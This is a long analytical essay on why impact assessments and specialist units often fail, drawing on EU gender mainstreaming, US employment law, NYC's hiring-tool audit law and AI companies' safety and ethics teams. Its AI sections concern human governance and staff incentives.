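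Hafner-Burton and Pollack reply that there is little evidence that persuasion works on this scale. Commission officials arrive with settled opinions, and an occasional training session has to compete with their professional background and their department's daily priorities. Hafner-Burton and Pollack agree that persuasion might succeed eventually. But its supporters can always answer a disappointing result by saying it is too early to judge, and by 2008 the Commission had been trying for more than a decade. They add that leaders may favour persuasion simply because they are unwilling to enforce the policy.

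The reply is a good criticism of persuasion, but it does not show that penalties avoid superficial compliance. Evaluations of aid agencies contain several examples of what the World Bank's advocates feared, such as the meaningless gender indicators that Asian Development Bank staff added to get loans approved.

The two sides disagree less if we ask what an official is penalised for. Suppose filling in a form quickly takes an official one day and a serious analysis takes ten. If a reviewer finds the document missing or returns it, the delay and extra work add another 20 days. The table shows the average total number of days under three kinds of checking.

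| What the official submits | Nobody checks | A reviewer checks only that the document exists | A reviewer reads it and returns 60% of quick forms and 10% of serious analyses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Quick form | 1 | 1 | 13 |
| Serious analysis | 10 | 10 | 12 |

If nobody checks, the official saves time by submitting nothing. If the reviewer checks only that the document exists, the quick form takes the least time, and doubling the penalty would not change this. The World Bank's advocates are right about this kind of incentive. A serious analysis becomes worthwhile only when the reviewer can distinguish it from a quick form often enough. With these numbers, the return rate for quick forms must be more than 45 percentage points higher than the rate for serious analyses. A reviewer who returned 37% of drafts at random would look strict, but the quick form would still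 take only 8.4 days on average, against 17.4 for the serious analysis.

So hard incentives need a competent reader, which makes them more expensive than a rule. At the World Bank, the subject covered by a rule also seems to have had more expert staff. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Reforming the World Bank* reported that bank staff had to analyse the environmental impact of every operation but had no such duty for gender. The bank had about 115 gender experts and an estimated 700 to 800 environmental experts. These figures do not show whether the environmental analyses changed more decisions.

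The theory could become impossible to refute. *Bureaucratic representation and gender mainstreaming in international organizations*, a study of the World Bank, observes that gender policies often fail even when organisations have clear mandates, written operational rules and support from senior leaders. A defender of the theory can answer that these incentives were not hard because nobody enforced them. That may well be true, but the answer is fair only if we judge how hard an incentive is before looking at the results.

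### What the view predicts for an AI company

An AI company might pay and promote its staff mainly for releasing models. In the earlier worked example, a company that bore less than about 24% of the harm from a bad launch would do better to ignore the test. An employee bears a much smaller share of that harm but may lose a bonus or a promotion if the launch slips. On the incentive view, staff may therefore work around an assessment even when the company would benefit from obeying it.

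The Commission's experience suggests that safety work at an AI company would be most thorough where it also improves the product, as gender work was in departments whose goals it already served. Staff would probably put more effort into preventing errors that annoy customers than into looking for a rare but dangerous capability. If product teams could decide which models need a full assessment, they would tend to decide that theirs did not, much as departments did with the green star. If the company set safety targets, staff would probably meet the ones that are easy to count, such as the number of tests completed before launch.

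Tying pay to safety could help, but a bonus for passing the safety tests gives staff a reason to choose easy tests and to interpret unclear results generously. The recruitment programme largely avoided this problem because hiring women was the goal itself, while a clean test result is only evidence of safety. It would be better to reward people for finding serious problems and acting on them, including by delaying a launch. This requires someone who can judge the work and whose own pay does not depend on the launch date.

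Such a bonus may also be too small to matter. If employees own shares that gain value with each successful release, they have a strong incentive to release regardless of how safety counts in their annual review. Senior executives usually have the most at stake, and they would have to design the stricter system. The EU's leaders mostly chose soft incentives for concerns that competed with economic growth, and executives may do the same for concerns that compete with revenue. In that case, the pressure would have to come from outside the company.

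To test these predictions, we would need to know how a company decides bonuses and promotions, and what happened to the careers of people who delayed a release. A published safety framework is weak evidence of either. It can commit the company to stopping a dangerous launch, but an employee deciding whether to raise a problem will care more about how the company treated the last person who raised one.

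## The view that organisations answer legal duties with paperwork

Some sociologists think organisations respond to a legal duty mainly by producing evidence that they have met it, and that courts and regulators gradually come to accept this evidence as compliance. This view is more pessimistic than the incentive view, which holds that organisations would take assessments seriously if the penalties were large enough and someone competent read the assessments. If the sociologists are right, stronger penalties will improve the documents without changing the decisions.

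### How a duty becomes a document

The idea goes back to *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), in which Meyer and Rowan asked why organisations have so many policies and procedures that hardly affect daily work. The usual answer was that formal structure helps to coordinate work, and they argued that it also earns trust. Investors, courts and the public have ideas about what a responsible organisation looks like, and an organisation that fits those ideas attracts money and avoids blame, whether or not its procedures achieve anything.

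In one of their examples, which is much like an impact assessment, a company commissions economic analyses of its plans that nobody reads or believes. The analyses still reassure investors, and if a plan fails, managers can use them to show that they decided carefully. Similarly, a No Smoking sign helps protect a company from a charge of negligence even if nobody enforces the ban.

When a procedure gets in the way of the work, for example because a general rule does not suit a particular case, the organisation can keep the procedure while its staff carry on much as before. This lasting gap between an organisation's formal rules and what its staff do is called decoupling. It is easier than refusing to follow the rule, which would lose the organisation the protection, or admitting that staff ignore the rule, which would be worse. Managers keep the gap out of sight by setting vague goals, avoiding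 close inspection, and counting activities instead of results, as in Meyer and Rowan's example of hospitals that "treat, not cure, patients".

Decoupling doesn't require anyone to lie. Staff assume their colleagues are doing their jobs properly, and outsiders such as accrediting agencies and boards of trustees often accept an organisation's credentials at face value. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews about 17 multinational companies and found that companies under identical pressures separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons, not always intentionally.

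Meyer and Rowan did not test their theory, and they did not expect it to apply equally everywhere. They argued that schools depend more than car makers on having the right procedures, because customers and governments can inspect each car, but it is much harder to show that a high school graduate is defective. Defects in a gender analysis of a pension law are similarly hard to show, while an AI model is closer to the car, provided that outsiders are allowed to test it.

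### Auditors who check the procedure

Sending in an auditor may not solve this problem. The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in his book *The Audit Society* that auditors often check the wrong thing. They cannot re-examine everything a large organisation does, so they check whether its internal controls exist and leave records. An auditor might confirm that a hospital has a procedure for reviewing unexpected deaths without finding out whether its doctors are any good. This gives the hospital a reason to invest in procedures that are easy to audit. Similarly, an auditor could confirm that an AI company's risk committee met and signed the right forms without ever testing the model.

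This mechanism seems plausible to me, but it is hard to say how common it is. In a later essay, *The audit society – second thoughts*, Power (2000) accepted that many of the book's claims needed more empirical support, and that researchers had yet to show that the growth of auditing was more than a British phenomenon.

### How courts came to accept the forms

There is better evidence from US employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work, but it left employers unsure what they had to do to comply. Edelman (2016), in *Working Law*, traces how companies supplied the answer themselves. It happened roughly as follows:

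1. Personnel managers and lawyers told employers what the legal risks were, and recommended policies, grievance procedures and equal opportunity offices.
2. These spread from company to company until they looked like normal good management.
3. Managers reinterpreted the law in their own terms, for example by treating racism as a personality conflict.
4. Employers' lawyers cited the procedures in court, and judges came to treat them as signs of fairness.
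5. Employers learned that having the procedure protected them, whether or not it worked.

Edelman calls this "legal endogeneity", because the meaning of the law comes partly from the organisations it regulates.

In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) tested the fourth step on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. They looked for "deference", where a judge treated a company's procedure as evidence against discrimination without properly asking whether it worked. In the district courts, deference appeared in 20% to 30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in over 35% by 1999. In the appeal courts, it rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30% by the mid-1990s.

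One example is a harassment case from 2000. The employer's policy told employees to report harassment to their immediate supervisor, who in this case was the alleged harasser, and did not promise to protect them from retaliation. The court acknowledged these flaws but ruled for the employer because "any reasonable policy will do".

Using the same sample, Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, estimated how much deference affected the result. They estimated that an employee who would otherwise have an even chance of winning at least part of the case would have about a 23% chance if the judge examined one of the employer's procedures and found it adequate, and about a 25% chance if the judge deferred to the procedure without examining it. Procedures that judges deferred to without examination therefore helped employers almost as much as those they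 examined and approved, and there were nearly twice as many of them.

Judges may instead have decided for the employer first and mentioned the procedure afterwards. The researchers cannot rule this out, but they give two reasons to doubt it explains everything. Deference made more difference in the opinions of liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. It made a similar difference when employers asked for judgment without a trial, a stage at which judges may not draw inferences against the employee. I find the first reason more convincing, because judges can draw such inferences without noticing.

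This research also has some good evidence for the incentive view. Krieger and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, which found that diversity training, diversity evaluations and networking programmes did little for women and minorities. But agreements that held employers to goals and timetables increased the number of women and minority managers. The European Commission's recruitment targets had a similar result.

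The theory does not mean that legal duties always end in paperwork. *Let's Talk* (2019), a review of Edelman's book, lists three factors that contribute to symbolic compliance: an ambiguous law, a lack of clear outcome measures, and legal intermediaries who interpret the law for companies. Algorithmic impact assessments probably involve all three. Metcalf and colleagues note that people still disagree about what counts as an adequate assessment and when it should happen.

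### Following the rule without reaching its aim

An organisation can also follow a policy that does little to achieve its intended result. Bromley and Powell (2012) call this means–ends decoupling in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*. They think it is now more common, and argue that researchers have concentrated too much on organisations that ignore their own policies.

The development banks may have moved from one problem to the other, because their staff went from leaving gender out of projects to including it in nearly all of them, often superficially. Bromley and Powell expect organisations in this position to become more complex, constantly reform themselves, and divert resources from their main goals. Denmark's aid agency is a good example of at least the constant reform, since it kept responding to critical evaluations with new strategies and tools.

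Penalties for skipping the procedure can't solve this problem, because nobody is skipping it. Someone has to find out whether the procedure works and change it if it doesn't.

### Where the two views disagree

Both views accept that an official will hand in a poor analysis if the reviewer checks only that one exists. They disagree about what happens when the reviewer reads the analysis. In the earlier example, where a quick form took one day and a serious analysis took ten, a careful reviewer made the serious analysis worthwhile.

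Suppose officials learn what the reviewer looks for. They can then spend four days on a document that has the right headings, tables and phrases but little thought behind it, and the reviewer sends back only 15% of such documents.

| What the official submits | Share returned | Average total days if a return costs 20 days | Average total days if a return costs 40 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick form | 60% | 13 | 25 |
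| Polished document | 15% | 7 | 10 |
| Serious analysis | 10% | 12 | 14 |

Doubling the penalty gets rid of the quick form, but the polished document remains the easiest option. The penalty would have to exceed 120 days for the serious analysis to take less time than the polished document. If the reviewer could not tell them apart at all, no penalty would be large enough.

Better reviewers would help, as a supporter of the incentive view would argue, but Edelman's work suggests that reviewers can get worse over time. Judges learned what a fair employer looks like partly from employers. A regulator who reads hundreds of assessments written from the same consultants' template may likewise come to treat that template as the standard for a good assessment. We should therefore track reviewers' standards over several years and be cautious about results from the first year or two.

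The two views also imply different effects from higher penalties. If penalties work, organisations should cancel or redesign more projects as penalties rise. If penalties mainly produce paperwork, the assessments should get longer and better written while the projects stay the same. Longer assessments alone would be consistent with either view.

### Privacy compliance in technology companies

The legal scholar Ari Waldman applied Edelman's theory to technology companies in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020) and *Industry Unbound* (2021), using interviews with people who work on privacy and product design. Waldman concluded that training sessions, audits and paper trails were taking the place of real privacy protection. Many engineers in earlier interviews thought of privacy mainly as data security. A company that takes this view can encrypt everything it collects without asking whether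 it should collect so much, which is usually the more important question for its users.

This looks much like what Edelman found in employment. But interviews are better evidence of how paperwork replaces substance than of how often it does, and we cannot learn from them what the same companies would have done without the law.

Under European data protection law, a company that fails to carry out a required assessment can be fined up to 2% of its worldwide turnover or €10 million, whichever is higher. However, it only has to consult the regulator if its own assessment finds that a high risk remains. Both views predict box-ticking when the fine for having no document is large and there is little chance that anyone will read the document, so this law may not be a good test of strong penalties.

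Selbst expects companies to shape algorithmic impact assessments in a similar way. A regulator cannot specify in advance every question that matters for every system, so it has to leave companies some discretion, which they will use in their own interest.

Hiring outside assessors may not help much. Selbst points out that they would probably depend on the industry for their income and would want a reputation for being easy to work with. There were already signs of this by 2021, when some firms offered "collaborative" audits and some companies used audits for public relations.

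Selbst still wants the assessments. He thinks they are most useful when a project's effects are unknown and hard to measure, when the people who could estimate those effects have too little reason to do so, and when the public has no other way to find out. He thinks algorithms meet all three conditions. He values the records and also hopes the practice will slowly make the industry more willing to be held accountable. He suggests that regulators fit their requirements to the way engineers already work by asking for documents at natural pauses in development.

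I think the argument about records is stronger than the one about culture. A regulator can learn something from a reluctant company's records, unless the company wrote them mainly to protect itself in court. The Commission's supporters of persuasion also hoped for a change in culture, and after a decade they had little to show for it.

Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* is more optimistic about rules that come from within companies. Katyal uses Edelman's word, "endogeneity", and hopes for more of it in civil rights enforcement. To Katyal, codes of conduct and impact statements seemed worth trying because legislators were reluctant to act and companies had most of the information. But Katyal combines these with protection for whistleblowers, which matters here because an employee may be the only person who can tell outsiders that an assessment is hollow.

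### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 is a useful case because researchers could count the audit summaries it required employers to publish. The city council passed the law in 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to help choose whom to hire or promote must notify candidates, have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, and publish a summary of the results.

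The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 30/40, or 0.75. US employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. But the law set no passing score, and under the city's guidance employers did not have to take any particular action in response to the results. An employer could therefore publish a bad result, continue using the tool and still comply fully.

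Employers also decide whether the law covers them. It applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. The city's 2023 rules define this as relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose a recruiter sees a score of 62 next to an applicant's CV and interview notes. If the employer says the score counts no more than the interview, the law does not apply, even if recruiters rarely call anyone who scores below 70. The employer does not have to register the tool or explain why it is exempt.

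In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. We can't tell from these figures whether disobedience was widespread, because we don't know how many of the employers the law covered. If it covered 5% of them, about 20 should have published audits, and nearly all of them did. If it covered half, fewer than one in ten did. The researchers call this "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell whether an employer with no published audit broke the law or was never required to publish one.

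Nearly all the audits the researchers found reported ratios above 0.8. They suggest that employers' discretion may explain this, since an employer with a bad result has a strong reason to decide that the law does not apply: publishing a low ratio could invite a discrimination lawsuit. It is also possible that some employers saw a bad result and fixed or abandoned the tool, in which case the law did some good that cannot be seen in the published audits.

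The city did little to find out. The New York State Comptroller found in a December 2025 audit that the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, relied mainly on complaints and received only two between July 2023 and June 2025. When the auditors called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints about a hiring tool, three quarters of the calls never reached the department. Complaints are a poor way to enforce this law because applicants seldom know that a tool has scored them.

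The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases. They could only call these potential because of the same uncertainty about who is covered, but the difference shows how much the findings depend on who does the review.

Supporters of the incentive view can fairly say that this law never tested strong penalties, because an employer that expects nobody to check has little reason to worry about fines. The fines themselves are large. They start at up to $500 and rise to as much as $1,500 for later violations, and each day of use counts separately, so a year of violations could cost an employer over half a million dollars for a single tool. The law's vague scope and weak enforcement explain most of what the researchers found, and more simply than the paperwork view does. That view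 predicts that organisations will produce documents, but most employers here published nothing.

The paperwork view is more useful for predicting how employers would respond to tougher enforcement. If the city began fining employers for missing audits without changing the definition, the cheapest response would often be a one-page memo stating that recruiters give the score no more weight than anything else, and recruiters could go on using the score as before. To prevent this, the city would have to cover every tool that scores or ranks applicants, whatever weight the employer claims to give it, and say what an employer must do when the ratio is too low. Enforcing those rules would be a much better test of which view is right.

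## The view that specialist units are absorbed or sidelined

The incentive and paperwork views mostly concern the officials who write assessments and the people who read them. Feminist critics of gender mainstreaming focused more on the specialists whose job was to press those officials, partly because several had done that job themselves. The critics argued that organisations adopted the specialists' methods but not the political aim behind them, and left the specialists too dependent and too weak to object.

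### A political demand becomes a technical task

Much of this criticism appeared in a 2004 issue of the *IDS Bulletin*, a development studies journal. In *Mainstreaming Gender or “Streaming” Gender Away*, Mukhopadhyay (2004) gives the example of an agriculture ministry, which can make sure that its advisers visit women as well as men and recommend techniques that suit the work women do. These technical improvements leave the ministry's goals unchanged. But the women may have no right to land except through a husband, and changing that means taking power and property from somebody. Mukhopadhyay, who advised governments and aid agencies on gender, found that both tolerated specialists only in the technical role.

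So the specialists produced checklists, planning tools and training courses, and organisations looked for things they could tick off. The director of Cambodia's largest human rights organisation told Mukhopadhyay that he understood gender mainstreaming to mean raising women's share of his staff to 30%. His donors approved, and most of their checklists included the number of women employed, which is easy to measure.

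Subrahmanian, in *Making Sense of Gender in Shifting Institutional Contexts*, adds that specialists had to simplify their case to get officials to listen. They argued that educating girls would raise productivity and improve children's health, which fitted what economists at the big lenders already believed. Governments now widely accept equal school enrolment as a goal, but Subrahmanian finds it hard to tell how much of this progress came from gender units and procedures, since the economic argument might have succeeded without them. That argument also gives officials no reason to pursue equality when it brings no economic benefit.

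Standing (2004), in *Gender, Myth and Fable*, blames a mistaken idea of how societies change. Standing had worked on health programmes in poor countries, where foreign donors paid for gender training and small "gender cells" in ministries. The donors hoped to create advocates inside the bureaucracy because campaigners outside it often wanted equality and officials rarely did. Standing thinks this kind of approach can seem to promise "the riches of political change without the long work of politics".

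Mainstreaming could also become a reason to close specialist projects. From 2000, Mukhopadhyay's department at the Royal Tropical Institute in Amsterdam worked on a Dutch-funded project that helped the rural women's directorate in Yemen's agriculture ministry reach women farmers. When the Dutch embassy had to cut its budget, it ended the project on the grounds that "gender had been mainstreamed". But most of the people now supposed to do the work were male advisers, who could not approach women farmers because of strict gender segregation.

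### How the European Commission's equality unit lost ground

*Gender mainstreaming vs positive action* (Stratigaki, 2005) describes something similar on a larger scale. Stratigaki worked in the European Commission's Equal Opportunities Unit from 1991 to 1999. The unit ran measures specifically for women, known as "positive action", and in the early 1990s it campaigned for more women in politics. Women's share of the European Parliament rose from 19% to 27%, and in 1995 five of the 20 commissioners were women, up from one. Some of the increase came from Sweden and Finland joining the EU that year. Stratigaki thinks the campaign's success made the unit a threat to the men who held power.

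The Commission adopted gender mainstreaming in February 1996. Two officials with no experience of gender equality drafted the policy, and their director rejected the gender equality unit's suggestions as a "women's ghetto" approach. Two months later the unit's head lost her post. The employment department gave management of the unit's main programme to a consortium of companies with no expertise in gender and discontinued seven of the unit's nine expert groups. The Commission also dropped a separate budget for equality in education, arguing that its new education programme had mainstreamed the subject. The new policy had no timetable, staff or money of its own.

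Stratigaki calls mainstreaming an "alibi" for getting rid of positive action, and argues that only deliberate opposition can explain what happened. The cuts are well documented, but the alibi is a claim about motives, made by someone who was on the losing side. Other factors may explain at least part of it. A European court judgment in 1995 had challenged positive action, the department was preoccupied with unemployment, and some officials may have sincerely believed that the new approach would replace the old one. Even so, the Commission cut the existing programmes before it had anything to put in their place.

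The unit did recover some influence. In 1998 it prepared a progress report that was much more critical than the 1996 policy and called for a "dual strategy" of mainstreaming plus specific measures for women. The rules for the EU's regional and social funds from 2000 to 2006 included both.

### Capture, lack of resources and lack of authority

A specialist unit can have too few staff, too little authority, or be captured, and each problem has a different solution, though critics often call all three co-optation. Suppose a unit is responsible for 100 projects, of which 20 have a serious problem. If it has only enough staff to examine 25 projects, it might find five problems, and managers might fix them all. If it finds all 20 but has no authority, managers might fix only the five that are convenient. If it has enough staff and authority but is captured, it might examine every project and report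 only the five problems that managers don't mind hearing about.

| The unit's weakness | Problems reported | Problems fixed | Fixed if the unit's staff doubles | Fixed if managers must act on every report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few staff | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| No authority | 20 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Capture | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Managers fix five problems in every case, so an outsider who sees only the result cannot tell what is wrong. Extra staff or authority would not help the captured unit and might do harm, because approval from a large and powerful unit is more reassuring.

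There is good evidence that gender units lacked staff and money. The Asian Development Bank planned for four gender specialists at its headquarters but had only two until 2008, according to Risby and Todd. They also quote an evaluation of European Commission aid, which found that the main budget for gender mainstreaming fell just as the programme it was meant to support was due to begin.

The evidence on authority is at least as good. Many agencies relied on focal points, staff who handled gender issues alongside another job. At the UN Development Programme, many focal points were among the lowest-ranking employees and had "no job description or clear sense of role". Norway's aid agency created a network of focal points in the late 1990s, but by 2004 the network had "disintegrated" because it lacked status, a mandate and management support.

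Better-informed focal points did not solve the problem. In 2002, evaluators found that focal points at Sweden's aid agency knew a lot about gender, but their colleagues treated the subject as the focal points' responsibility. Britain's aid department instead made all its staff responsible, with general guidance from advisers who had other priorities. Its evaluators concluded that "diffused responsibility all too easily equates to no responsibility". Mukhopadhyay had made the same complaint about international organisations generally. An agency therefore seems to need both a specialist who knows the subject and managers who are accountable for acting on the specialist's advice.

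The European Commission had the same weakness decades after its first mainstreaming policy. From 2016 to 2019 it relied on a group of officials from different departments to steer and monitor the work. The European Court of Auditors found that the group lacked the authority to do this effectively, and that few of its members were formally responsible for gender equality in their own departments. The group was supposed to consider publishing a progress report in 2017, but no report appeared.

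The critics mostly infer capture. Demonstrating it would require comparing what a unit objected to before and after it came to depend on the organisation, and none of these critics does that. Mukhopadhyay's own unit provides the closest thing to such evidence. In a 2003 reorganisation, colleagues questioned whether the unit should exist, because they thought gender was too narrow a field. The unit renamed itself "Social Development and Gender Equity" and had to keep proving its credentials in social development. Such pressure could lead to capture, but Mukhopadhyay published a scathing article about mainstreaming the following year. The Commission's equality unit also became more openly critical after losing its head and most of its expert groups. Both units look sidelined, not captured. However, specialists who have adopted their employer's priorities seldom write articles complaining about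 it, so captured units may be more common than this literature suggests.

There is better evidence that organisations absorbed the specialists' ideas. *The Co-optation of Gender Concepts in EU policies* (Stratigaki, 2003) follows the phrase "reconciliation of working and family life" through EU documents from 1974 to 2002. The phrase was first used to promote equality between women and men at work, but its meaning shifted to suit the EU's economic priorities. This can happen to an idea even if the unit that introduced it remains independent.

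### The case for working from inside

Defenders of gender units think the critics expect too much. Subrahmanian shares many of the criticisms but argues that it is unfair to expect a few officials to transform relations between women and men and then blame them when they fail. Blaming them overlooks their small victories and their daily battles with colleagues. Subrahmanian would drop the term "gender mainstreaming" and judge its parts, such as policy reform and political advocacy, separately. Subrahmanian reports that Standing likewise suggests working out what bureaucracies can deliver and helping them deliver it.

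Rosalind Eyben made a related defence in her 2010 paper "Subversively accommodating". According to the summary in Gender & Development's *Beyond Gender Mainstreaming Key Resources*, Eyben accepts that the "radical promise" of mainstreaming has dimmed, but wants researchers to look less at institutions and more at what individual feminist officials do within them.

Australia is the defenders' best example. Its Labor governments appointed feminist officials, known as "femocrats", and expected them to be advocates. Subrahmanian, drawing on work by Jill Blackmore, writes that the femocrats used an analysis of the government's budget to show how little money went to women, while feminist teachers and parents' groups put pressure on schools from outside. When mainstreaming arrived, many femocrats opposed it as premature because most managers did not think the lack of women was a problem. After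 conservative governments returned to power in 1996, they dismantled much of what the femocrats had built.

Stratigaki describes a similar pattern at the Commission. Three women commissioners achieved a good deal in the late 1990s, including an EU initiative on violence against women that the Commission's lawyers had opposed, but their wider effect on how the Commission made policy faded when they left. So insiders can clearly change decisions, at least with sympathetic leaders and outside allies, but it is much less certain that a unit can protect those gains after the leaders change.

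### Ethics staff in AI companies

Technology companies began hiring specialists in AI ethics in large numbers in the late 2010s. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. Colleagues were generally friendly to the ethics staff, but the staff usually had no authority to require changes before a launch, and product managers controlled the time and money that changes would need. One former ethics worker said that sometimes no vice president was willing to back a team "getting in the way of somebody's product launch".

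They had to rely on persuasion, much like gender specialists. One avoided the words "ethics" and "fairness" and told product teams, "I'm here to help you make a better product." That is probably a good tactic when an unfair model is also a worse model, but it is not much use when the company would do better not to build the product. Several interviewees had seen a case where the right answer was to leave AI out of a feature.

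Company targets made persuasion harder. A former intern had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restricting it, and never saw anyone produce evidence that strong. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships that ethics staff depended on, and the same intern had three bosses in three months.

Some managers never heard any objections. A director at a large company told the researchers that he had never needed to consult its fairness team and that ethical problems "rarely surface" there. But academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

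When persuasion failed, ethics staff could only object loudly, which put them at risk. One man left a company where he had started the ethics work because he expected to become a whistleblower and had no protection. He thought people in such jobs were often too junior to tell a team to cancel a launch. Many interviewees believed the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups, and pointed to Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google had made headlines.

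These accounts point to a lack of authority much more than to capture, because the people who gave them still disagreed with their employers. But the sample may favour that conclusion, since contented or captured staff may have had less to say. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, and many refused to take part, often because of confidentiality agreements.

Ali and colleagues also cite a survey in which 80% of people who audit algorithms said they had made recommendations that were not implemented. That figure would include an auditor who had only one minor recommendation turned down, so it doesn't show how often recommendations are rejected.

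Newer research is somewhat more encouraging. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who do this work, published between 2019 and August 2025. It found that awareness had grown, the work had become more professional and routine, and companies used more toolkits and guidelines, but staff still often lacked training and support from their organisations. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, so they know the industry well but are also part of it.

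The progress is real, but it resembles the development banks' progress in including gender in nearly every project. Routine reviews and better toolkits make it more likely that someone will notice a problem, but they do not give that person more power to get it fixed.

### When a company breaks up a safety team

AI companies have also closed specialist teams, and justified this in much the same way as the Dutch embassy in Yemen did. In November 2023, Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most members to the group that builds its generative AI products. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to study how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both of the team's leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team, saying that it was integrating the work more deeply across its research.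 Jan Leike, one of the leaders, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

Integrating safety researchers with the people training a model could be an improvement. The researchers will hear about problems sooner, and their colleagues can no longer assume that safety is another team's job. But "integration" can also be a euphemism for a cut. The announcement won't show which it is, but it would become clear from how many people work mainly on safety a year later, how much computing power they get, and whether a named person is still responsible for the work. In Yemen, it would have been enough to ask whether the remaining advisers could speak to women farmers.

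### Where assessors should sit

Reviewers inside a product group hear about a design early, when it is still easy to change. Ali and colleagues' interviewees had good experiences when teams consulted them at the idea stage. But teams often came to them only after training a model, which led to a scramble before the launch date. The drawback of being inside the group is that the reviewers' boss is usually responsible for meeting that date.

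A unit that reports to the chief executive can appeal past the product manager. But the chief executive also has to consider revenue and competitors, and can overrule the unit as easily as the product manager could. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision on whether to deploy a model, informed by an internal safety group's recommendations.

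Board members have less to do with launch dates, but they generally work part-time and know mainly what the staff tell them. In September 2024, OpenAI made its safety committee an independent board committee with the power to delay a release. Such a committee would be more useful if safety staff could bring concerns to it without going through the executives who want to launch.

An organisation has less power to reorganise outside assessors than its own, but it can leave them out more easily. In 2019 the EU's gender equality institute, EIGE, which is a separate agency from the Commission, developed a method for tracking how much of the EU's regional and social funding went to gender equality. Several member states tested it. The European Court of Auditors reports that the Commission strongly advised EIGE not to publish the method, and set up its own group on the same subject without involving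 EIGE. To avoid being left out in this way, an outside assessor of AI models would need a right to see the model and a right to publish.

A specialist unit's position in an organization may matter less than what the organization's leaders want. Under a 1993 policy, each Ethiopian ministry had a women's affairs department. Mukhopadhyay compared several of them in 2002 and found that the education ministry's department helped write the national policy on girls' schooling, while the agriculture ministry's produced guidelines that nobody had to follow. The two departments had similar formal positions, but the education minister wanted more girls in school, and the agriculture ministry prioritized commercial farms that could compete abroad.

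The Commission's latest reform partly tests whether a specialist unit's place in the organization matters. The Commission that took office in 2019 created a Task Force for Equality, run by the Secretariat-General, which coordinates all the departments. This is roughly like moving an ethics team from one division of a company to the chief executive's office. The auditors finished their work in February 2021, the same month the task force issued its first guidance, so they could not say whether the reform helped. The task force also covers five other kinds of discrimination, so any effect on gender equality will be hard to attribute to its position.

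Reorganisations at AI companies could provide better evidence, because they are frequent and some have nothing to do with safety. If a company moved its reviewers out of a product group but kept the same people and budget, researchers could compare how many serious problems managers fixed before and after the move. The share of recommendations that managers accept would be a poor measure, because a unit that gets nine of ten minor requests accepted would score higher than one that gets 20 of 50 serious requests accepted.

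A company could also run an experiment in which it randomly assigns reviewers to report to either a product manager or the board, and gives both groups the same file containing a known serious fault. If the board's reviewers object more often, placement affects reviewers' independence. If both groups object equally often but managers fix the fault only when the board's reviewers raise it, placement affects reviewers' authority. Experiments are rare in this field; Deng and colleagues found only two controlled ones among their 161 studies.

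## The view that nobody checks whether assessments were right

An impact assessment is a forecast, and people get better at forecasting when they find out how their forecasts turned out. A weather forecaster finds out the next day, but an official who predicts that a new benefit will help mothers return to work may never find out, because the effect takes years to appear, the official has changed jobs by then, and nobody is assigned to check. On the learning view, this is why assessments stay weak and why managers ignore them, since nobody can point to past assessments that proved right. The remedy is a feedback loop, a routine that compares predicted with actual effects and uses the difference to correct the system and later assessments.

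If this view is right, a strict reviewer with real power will achieve less than the incentive view suggests. Without knowing how accurate past assessments were, the reviewer can judge only whether an assessment looks thorough, and a method that looks thorough may still predict badly.

### What an organisation needs in order to learn

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 5% of an AI company's systems are harmful, and that its test flags 80% of harmful systems and 10% of safe ones. The company can't know the test is this good until it has seen some outcomes. If it cancels every flagged launch, about 1.2% of the systems it does launch will be harmful. If the test were worthless and flagged systems at random, the figure would be 5%. A run of 50 launches without harm would happen about 56% of the time with the good test and 8% with the worthless one, so it would be fairly strong evidence that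 the test works. A company that launched a system every three weeks could collect this evidence in about three years, while a ministry that passed two major laws a year would need 25 years.

Even then, the company would not learn which of its warnings were false alarms, because nobody can observe whether a cancelled system would have caused harm. Limited trials of some flagged systems would help where any harm would be small and reversible, but they would be reckless where the feared harm is catastrophic.

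The prediction also has to be specific enough to be proved wrong. "The programme may affect women and men differently" is compatible with any result, but participation figures could disprove "women will make up at least 40% of participants by the third year". Officials who expect to be blamed for wrong forecasts have good reason to write vague ones.

### Environmental promises that nobody monitored

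*Toward a smarter NEPA* (Karkkainen, 2002) makes the best-known version of this argument about the US National Environmental Policy Act. The Act relies on predictions made before a project starts, which are inevitably inexact and open to dispute. Because opponents can challenge an inadequate impact statement in court, agencies protect themselves by writing long, expensive documents that contain little useful information.

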